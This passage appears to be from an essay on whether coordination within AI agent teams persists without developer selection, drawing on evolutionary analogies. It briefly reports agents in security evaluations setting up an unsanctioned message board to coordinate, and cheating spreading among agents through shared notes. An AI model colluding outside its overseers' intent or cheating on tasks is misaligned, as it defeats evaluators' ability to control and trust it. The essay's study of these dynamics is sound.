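1. Developers can copy weights, code, prompts and files exactly, so a team's organization does not decay with age.
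2. Some organization benefits every member. An agent that ignores a shared convention makes its own work harder.
3. Newcomers can learn this kind of organization from the team's messages and files.
4. So at least this part can continue after developers stop selecting for it, even if the members change.

The case against has different premises:

1. A stable trait must withstand change, and a frozen team has not faced any.
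2. Change is likely, because developers replace models and train them for new purposes.
3. Some organization costs a member more than it gains. An agent whose score depends only on its own output loses time by checking a colleague's work, so training on individual scores will discourage checking.
4. Teams do not produce new teams, so a well-organized team cannot spread by leaving more descendants. Developers decide what to copy.
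5. So the organization lasts only as long as someone outside the team wants it.

Most of these premises are compatible, because they concern different traits. The first argument applies to conventions like those in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, though nobody seems to have shown that newcomers to an AI team can take over a whole division of labour. The second applies to cooperation that goes against a member's own interest, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, where learners went back to defecting once the incentives stopped. Its conclusion is too strong, since it doesn't follow for traits that benefit every member.

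Organization can also arise against developers' wishes. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately during security evaluations set up a message board and assigned each other work.

### Who copies an AI team

The fourth premise of the case against would weaken if teams could pass on their own organization. This would require agents to write down how they work, new teams to receive the text, and teams with better text to found more new teams. Agents already do the first. For instance, the teams in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) build and revise a shared map of their tasks as they work. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator also writes the instructions for each sub-agent it creates, but these sub-agents report back to it and do not found their own teams.

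A trait can also weaken a lot when it is passed on in writing. In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat raised later cheating by 38 percentage points within a conversation, but by only 7 points through notes. If every handover kept the same share of the effect, about 1 point would remain after a second handover. Copying all the files would preserve more, but at present a developer usually decides whether to copy them.

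Rainey imagined a rule for passing on the contents of people's AI devices, which addresses the same problem. The devices differ because their algorithms learn from different users, but they do not reproduce, so copying their contents would supply the missing heredity.

Rainey's prediction that the rule would become unnecessary is based partly on an experiment with 60 communities of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded the half furthest from an equal mixture and used each remaining community to start two new ones. Mixed communities remained after 35 rounds. When the experimenters chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green cells took over every one.

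The experiment shows that selection can maintain a partnership, but it ended while the experimenters were still selecting. The evidence for persistence comes from a related model, in which the two types of bacteria evolve interactions that restore the mixture, so new communities continue to resemble their parents after the scaffold is gone. Both types reproduce and mutate, but an AI device does neither by itself. Rainey also doubts that the information parents pass on could ever be free of outside influence. A company could change every device in a single update, long before selection over human generations had much effect.

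A team made up only of AI agents is even further from the biological cases, because none of its members reproduces. Cheating in Vaid's teams spread because agents read one another's work, not because cheats outgrew their neighbours as they do in bacteria. Deleting a cheat from the shared record might therefore stop it from spreading, though Vaid leaves this to future research. A developer who has kept the old weights, code, prompts and files can also restore a lost organization in minutes, whereas bacteria would have to evolve it again.
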